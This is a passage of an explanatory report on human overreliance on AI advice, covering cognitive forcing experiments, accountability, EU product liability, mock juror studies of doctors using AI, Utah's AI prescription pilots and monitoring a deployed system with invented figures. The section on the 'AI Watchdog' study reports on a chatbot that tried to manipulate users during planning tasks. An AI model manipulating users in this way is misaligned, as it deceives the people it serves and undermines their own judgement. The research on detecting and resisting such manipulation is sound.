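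The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the choice between them depends on other factors. People sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for, which favours showing it on request, but a doctor who is confident and wrong may never ask for it. A delay gives people time to form their own view, though they may spend that time on something else. Having people answer first records their initial judgement, which an institution needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

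### Whether answering first helps

The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues deferred to the AI less when they answered first. But two other experiments suggest that answering first offers little protection.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then received one of six aids, such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence. Participants changed 94 of their 203 initially right answers (46%) to wrong ones when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 initially wrong answers (42%) when it was right. They gave up right answers about as readily as wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time. Since everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether doing so improved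 their final answers.

Spillner and colleagues found a slightly better result in the experiment where people predicted which students would drop out. Among the 283 participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice, those it disagreed with switched in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. The format of the explanation mattered, at least for people with no experience of AI. When they read a written explanation, they switched 77% of the time if the AI was right and 73% if it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them judge the advice. Participants also spent only about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them, which saves time but means that nobody catches a mistake the person and the AI both make.

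Spillner and colleagues (2026) compared people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it immediately. They found no evidence that answering first reduces overreliance. Among the 298 participants, it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6, with or without an explanation. The two papers should not count as independent evidence, because they use the same task and seem to share 146 participants.

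#### Why the results conflict

The most important difference may be whether people could see the AI's mistakes. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so someone who had seen rice in a photograph could notice that it was missing from the list. In the 2026 experiment, the explanation showed the three facts about a student that best supported the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. Participants who studied it closely would have found more reasons to agree. Forcing people to think makes careless acceptance harder, but it can't supply the information they need to check the AI's answer.

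The comparisons also differ. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing designs, so their main result isn't specific to answering first. Everyone in the 2026 experiment saw the same four wrong predictions, and the result might have been different with other students. Because the task had only two possible answers, some people counted as overrelying on the AI would have reached its wrong answer by themselves.

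Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put effort into a first answer were more open to advice afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with their 2025 finding that people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. A bank considering this design should test it on its own officers and applications before making it compulsory.

### Questions, warnings and partial explanations

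Forcing can also be done with a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing their mental workload. The results suggest that this works better than asking what would happen if a step changed, and that asking both questions may be useless or even harmful. In medicine, the question about assumptions might be "What does this diagnosis assume about when the fever started?"

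Requiring more effort from people does not always protect them better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. They went along with the chatbot in 71.7% of decisions without a warning and 53.7% with a well-timed one. Adding a written reflection to the warning had no detectable benefit, though a small benefit could have gone undetected with only 30 people per group. The paper also cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies, in which forcing designs failed to counter a biased AI.

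Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper, tested this with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more. This would be expected if people check less when checking takes more effort, because filling in the gaps takes effort.

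### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also present evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that most cognitive forcing still explains only the machine's decision, and proposes hypothesis-driven support instead. For example, a doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis could ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for viral meningitis. Because the AI doesn't recommend a diagnosis, she has to use the evidence to decide.

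The best test is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 study in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave only descriptive flags, such as a risk of violence, and no recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

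People would also be safe from bad advice if they ignored the flags, so a hospital needs to know whether doctors still benefit from flags when the AI is right. In the meningitis example, withholding the program's verdict could mean up to ten fewer correct diagnoses per hundred.

Presenting arguments on both sides can also make a case look more evenly balanced than it is. A reader who sees three reasons for a diagnosis and three against it may think the odds are even when the diagnosis is 95% likely. The display should show how strong each argument is. Whoever designs the display also decides which evidence to include, and so can steer the reader without recommending anything.

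### Showing people where to look

An AI that shows its uncertainty can help people decide which cases to check carefully. Suppose the AI in the invented lending example marks 20 of every 100 applications as uncertain, and those 20 contain seven of its ten mistakes. A check is worth 0.35 × 0.8 × 40 = 11.2 minutes on a marked application, but only 1.2 minutes on any other. The officer therefore has good reason to spend six minutes checking each of the 20 marked applications, but little reason to do so for the other 80.

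Warning people when the AI is uncertain works only if the AI is wrong more often in those cases and people respond to the warning. Evidence on whether people respond is mixed. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, adding the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In the diabetes experiment, people became more accurate after seeing the AI's confidence, but only 18 people received that aid.

Training people on a program's known errors could also make checking easier. A radiologist who has seen ten scans on which a program mistook a healed fracture for a tumour knows what to look for on the next one. There is little direct evidence for this. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a study in which training reduced people's biases and made them take more advice, but the advice came from humans, and taking more advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. Buçinca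 and colleagues cite studies in which measures taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. Training also goes out of date when a new version of the program makes different mistakes.

### Time, workload and dislike

Checking takes time. In the 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the others, a difference of about 10 seconds for each of the 15 cases. A 30-second wait on each of 40 daily applications would take 20 minutes of an officer's day. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that forcing people to stop and think may also worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many warnings that they stop responding to them.

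People often dislike the designs that best protect them from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people considered the "what if" question more helpful, but the question about assumptions reduced overreliance more. In the diabetes experiment, people who had to answer the AI's questions rated ease and usefulness at 3.85 on average, compared with 5.44 for people who got a written explanation. A hospital that lets doctors choose their favourite display could therefore get one that makes errors harder to catch.

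Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may refuse to use systems with forcing designs. Suppose one design prevents five mistakes per 100 cases in which doctors use it, but they use it in only 40% of cases. Another prevents three per 100, and doctors use it in 90% of cases. Over 100 cases, the first prevents 2 mistakes and the second 2.7. However, the dislike may be mild. When people rated their agreement that they would like to use the system often, the average was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether they would stop using the system.

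The burden and benefit of forcing also vary between people. Participants who enjoy demanding mental work gained most from forcing designs, but they also liked and trusted them less than the simpler ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A bank could ask officers to answer first only when the AI is unsure or a mistake would be especially costly.

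### Signs that people have stopped checking

People may check carefully in the first month and hardly at all by the sixth, so an institution has to keep measuring how well they check. The simplest sign of too little checking is an override rate well below the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and officers overrule it in 2, at least 8 mistakes go uncorrected. A higher override rate doesn't prove that officers are checking, because they may be overruling the wrong cases.

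Reading time is less reliable, because people may decide easy cases faster. In the dropout experiment, quick answers were at least as accurate as slow ones. A supervisor should look instead at cases where the AI disagrees with the officer's first answer. If officers spend no longer on these cases than on others, or stop opening the linked documents, they are probably not using the explanation to settle the disagreement.

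When people have to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, they may start entering anything to reach it. Their first answers then become less accurate or repeat the same option. Written justifications can also get worse, until most repeat one stock sentence.

The most direct test is to give staff old cases that include known AI mistakes, without telling them which ones. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes in January and 15 of 50 in June, the bank knows they are checking less, even if its satisfaction survey hasn't changed. The test should also include cases where the AI was right, because an officer who rejects everything would catch all 50 mistakes.

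## Assigning responsibility and deciding whether to deploy

Even a perfect explanation of each loan refusal would not determine who is responsible when human review gets worse. If planted test cases show that loan officers catch half as many mistakes in June as in January, someone at the bank has to give them more time, change the display or switch the system off. Someone also has to answer to the applicants whom the bank wrongly refused in the meantime.

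### What accountability requires besides an explanation

Accountability for a decision made with AI requires a named person with the time and power to overrule the system, records that let others reconstruct the decision, a way to challenge it, and someone who pays compensation for harm. The AI Act's oversight articles cover parts of the first two requirements. An explanation can support all four, or make it harder to notice that one is missing. The table uses the earlier example of the applicant whose income the bank recorded as €2,400 instead of €4,200.

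| Requirement | The explanation supports it | The explanation only appears to support it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who can overrule | The officer sees the €2,400, opens the payslip and approves the loan | The officer sees the €2,400 but has no time to open the payslip |
| Records | The bank stores the reasons together with the data and model version behind them | The bank generates new reasons when the applicant complains |
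| A way to challenge | The letter gives the figure and the name of someone who can correct it | The letter gives the figure, but the reviewer runs the same model on the same data |
| Someone who pays | The reasons help the applicant prove that the bank's error cost her the loan | The bank explains the error clearly and leaves her with the loss |

A bank can calculate whether an officer has enough time to check the AI's reasons. Suppose she handles 80 applications in an eight-hour day, reading each file takes four minutes, and checking the AI's reasons takes another six. Reading takes 320 minutes, which leaves 160, enough to check the reasons for 26 applications. The bank may put her name on the other 54 decisions, but she had no real chance to find a mistake in them.

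Records can be wrong without anyone intending it. If an applicant complains after a year and the bank asks its language model to explain the refusal, the model will write a fluent answer, but the model or its data may have changed since the decision. Even the same model may list different factors each time, as Bolla and colleagues found. The bank should therefore save the explanation the officer saw, along with the officer's first answer, final decision and reason for any override.

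### Who feels responsible and who gets the blame

An explanation may also make the person using a system feel less responsible for the result. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All got recommendations from an AI, and 102 also saw Shapley values for the features behind each recommendation. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers tampered with its inputs until it was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected 0.6 wrong answers.

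Participants who found the AI more transparent held it more responsible for the outcome. The path coefficient, which estimates how strongly one measure depends on another, was 0.66. Those who held the AI more responsible also gave up right answers more often (0.33). Matschak and colleagues suggest that people check less carefully when they don't expect to have to justify the outcome themselves.

The explanations had much less effect. The correlation between seeing them and attributing responsibility to the AI was 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation and could be due to chance. The strong link is between two sets of questionnaire answers from the same people, and someone who liked the AI may have given it high marks on both. One item asked whether the outcome was "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI", so a participant could agree that the AI had contributed and still feel fully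 responsible. The stakes were also low, so the experiment gives a reason to test for this effect in hospitals and banks but doesn't show that it occurs there.

Matschak and colleagues propose reminding users that the final decision is theirs, or making them justify changing their answer to match the AI's, but didn't test either measure.

The public may blame the user no matter how responsible she felt. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France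 plane and the safety driver in an Uber car as examples.

Companies often promise that a "human in the loop" will always be able to overrule the machine. Elish objects that shared control is more complicated in practice, according to the University of Miami School of Law. An explanation could make the problem worse. Suppose a bank officer has time to check only a third of her files and approves a wrong refusal. If the bank can show that the reasons were on her screen, she will look careless. A log of how many minutes she had per case would be a fairer record of her control.

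### What Europe's new liability rules cover

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims. A hospital counts as the manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system and puts it into service.

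People can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A patient could therefore have a claim if a program missed their meningitis, but a refused loan or a longer prison sentence isn't covered. The patient would also have to show that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A single wrong diagnosis may not be enough to show this if the program has a published accuracy of 90%.

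An injured patient who can't see inside the software would struggle to prove a defect. A 2025 review, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, identifies this opacity as a main obstacle to establishing what caused an error. To address this, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, in an easily understood form if necessary. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, but it would need good records and explanations that prove reliable when tested.

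Under the directive, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation for harm caused by a defect, even if a doctor's oversight also contributed. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, such as a patient's claim that a hospital used an AI system negligently. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. According to a draft from the Council of the EU, it would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof. Without it, people suing a hospital or bank for using AI carelessly rely mostly on national law, or on the GDPR if the organisation mishandled their data.

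### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested on 2,000 US adults whether a doctor takes a legal risk by departing from standard care on an AI's recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

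Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. Her doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose and AI advice | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
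|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI advised. Agreement with the AI therefore helped the doctor at least as much as following standard care. German physicians seemed to give the AI even more weight when the dose was nonstandard. But every average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find all four decisions defensible. A real trial would also include competing experts and far more detail.

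Radiologists face a related problem when an AI finds something they miss. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it.

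Both radiologists made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same brain damage in both cases, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but reduces legal liability. However, Spillner and colleagues found that answering first made people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a hospital that adopts double reading for legal reasons could end up with more errors.

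Earlier experiments by the same team, with 652 and 682 mock jurors, also found that people judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had caught. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced this effect. Suppose an AI flags 200 scans, 190 of them wrongly, and the radiologist dismisses the 190 false alarms and one real bleed. A jury that hears only about the bleed will think she ignored a warning. Telling the jury about the false alarms lets it see why she doubted the AI.

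None of these experiments compared an AI that gave reasons with one that didn't. An explanation could protect a doctor by showing why she followed the advice, or count against her by showing what she overlooked.

#### How liability affects adoption

Liability can have opposite effects on the purchase of a system and on its use. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily stop doctors from following AI advice and may encourage them to. If it does, a doctor who rightly doubts the program has a legal reason to follow it, which adds to automation bias. A radiologist who is afraid to dismiss an AI flag can order another scan. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one of the researchers points out that unneeded follow-up worries patients and raises healthcare costs.

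All the doctors in these experiments worked with AI that their hospital had already installed. A hospital that is still deciding may worry that the system will create a permanent record of every finding its radiologists dismiss. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Radiologists who expect to be held liable for a vendor's mistakes have good reason to oppose buying its product, however good its explanations are. A contract in which the vendor agrees to cover claims over those mistakes might increase adoption more than better explanations would.

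### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state agreed to relax its rules for one year for Nolla Health, the company behind the system. Physicians supervise the system less closely as it treats more people, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

| Stage | What physicians review |
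|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Every prescription, afterwards |
| Later patients | A weekly sample, afterwards |

The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). These limits make later review reasonable, because a physician who finds a poor choice the next day can usually correct it before it does much harm, whereas for a patient with untreated meningitis the correction could come too late.

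Utah's safeguards restrict what the AI can do and have physicians check the results, so they would work even if the AI gave no reasons. But as ASCO AI in Oncology describes the scheme, its stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on its error rate. A hospital copying the scheme should add a maximum error rate for each stage.

The early stages of deployment can prove little about safety. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is still about 3%. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. Weekly samples also detect problems slowly. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and physicians check 20 a week, they have a 33% chance of finding at least one error in a given week and an 80% chance over four weeks.

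Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians who saw the recommendation before forming their own view may have agreed too easily. The company's chief medical advisor is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so independent reviewers should check some of the cases.

An earlier pilot in Utah, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, includes more of the elements of accountability. Physicians review its first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that the AI must pass complicated cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for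 a human review. Such state agreements can also require companies to compensate users and pay fines, as JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains.

People still disagreed about who should have the power to stop the renewal pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Utah's medical licensing board challenged the pilot and argued that the board was best placed to judge whether the AI met the standard of care. The state's AI office declined to suspend it. It is also unclear how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

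### Deciding whether to deploy

Before discussing price, an institution should ask for the system's accuracy on the institution's own past cases, broken down by group, and the accuracy of a simple, readable model on the same cases. It should also ask for the results of faithfulness tests and of a user study in which some of the system's advice was wrong. The vendor should list known failures, give the institution access to logs, and state in the contract which claims it will pay.

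The institution should then write down which results it would accept, before it sees any. Otherwise, a committee that has spent a year on a project will find reasons to accept whatever the test shows.

Some problems should end the process whatever the average accuracy:

- The vendor won't allow testing on the institution's own cases.
- Nobody will have the time and authority to overrule the system.
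- The law requires accurate reasons and the system can't supply them.
- Mistakes would cause serious harm before anyone could discover them, and the system makes more of them than people do now.
- A simpler model does about as well.

#### A worked decision with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital is considering the meningitis program. It randomly assigns its doctors to two groups. One group judges past cases with the program and its explanations, and the other judges the same cases without them. The cases include 300 adults and 100 children who had bacterial meningitis, and many patients who didn't. All the figures are invented.

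| Threshold set before the test | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: missed cases fall by at least 3 percentage points | From 12% to 7% | Yes |
| Children: missed cases don't rise | From 10% to 14% | No |
| Doctors reject at least half of the program's wrong diagnoses | 58% | Yes |
| Changing the inputs cited as reasons changes the output as predicted in at least 90% of tests | 93% | Yes |
| Reading the output and reasons takes at most 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Yes |

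Across all patients, missed cases fall from 46 to 35 out of 400, but among children they rise from 10 to 14. A hospital that looked only at the total would approve the program for everyone. The increase among children could be due to chance, but this hospital had decided beforehand to require evidence that the program worked in each group. It therefore approves the program for adults only and has the vendor block its use for children.

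Each year the hospital sees 400 adults with suspected meningitis, of whom 60 have it. The program should reduce missed cases from about 7.2 to 4.2 a year. If unnecessary treatment also falls from 20% to 10% of the 340 adults without meningitis, 34 fewer people will receive antibiotics they don't need. The hospital decides to go ahead, assuming the program will cost €60,000 a year, including doctors' time and monitoring. That is €20,000 for each missed case prevented, before counting the benefit to those 34 people.

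As in Utah, a senior physician reviews every case among the first 100 patients. Only about 15 of them will have meningitis, which is too few to distinguish a 7% rate of missed cases from a 12% rate. This review can reveal a gross failure, such as a faulty connection to the laboratory, but the hospital needs longer monitoring to learn whether the benefit is real.

#### What to monitor

The hospital should count overrides separately for cases where the program was right and cases where it was wrong. It can usually tell which from later laboratory results. The next table, also invented, covers the first year and assumes that a doctor who overrules a wrong diagnosis replaces it with the right one.

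| | Program right, doctor overruled it | Program wrong, doctor overruled it | All overrides | Right final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 9 of 180 | 12 of 20 | 21 | 183 of 200 |
| Next six months | 17 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 21 | 167 of 200 |

Doctors overruled the program 21 times in each period, so the override rate did not change. But in the second period most of the overrides were mistakes, and the doctors made fewer correct diagnoses than the 180 they would have made by always following the program. The hospital should find out why. Perhaps new staff had no training, or a redesigned screen hid the most useful reasons for the program's diagnoses.

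A bank has no repayment records for applicants it refused, so it can instead use planted cases or lend to a small random sample of applicants the system would refuse.

An appeals process needs a similar check on the refusals that nobody appeals. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 appeal and 20 win. If the bank re-examines 200 of the other 950 refusals and finds 10 wrong, about 48 of the 950 were probably wrong. The bank should ask those 10 applicants whether they understood the original letter, since a poor explanation may be why they didn't appeal.

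Drift is a gradual change in the patients, the data or the institution's habits that makes a system less accurate. It can begin long before anyone sees more errors, so the hospital should monitor the system's inputs as well as its errors. For example, if the system relies on spinal-tap orders, a rise in those orders is a warning even while its recent accuracy looks good. A vendor's update can change a system's behaviour suddenly, so the hospital should repeat its tests before installing one.

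For each of these measures, the hospital should decide in advance what level triggers an investigation and what level suspends the program. A named physician should be able to suspend it without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. Doctors also need regular practice at diagnosing meningitis without the program, or the hospital may be unable to switch it off safely.
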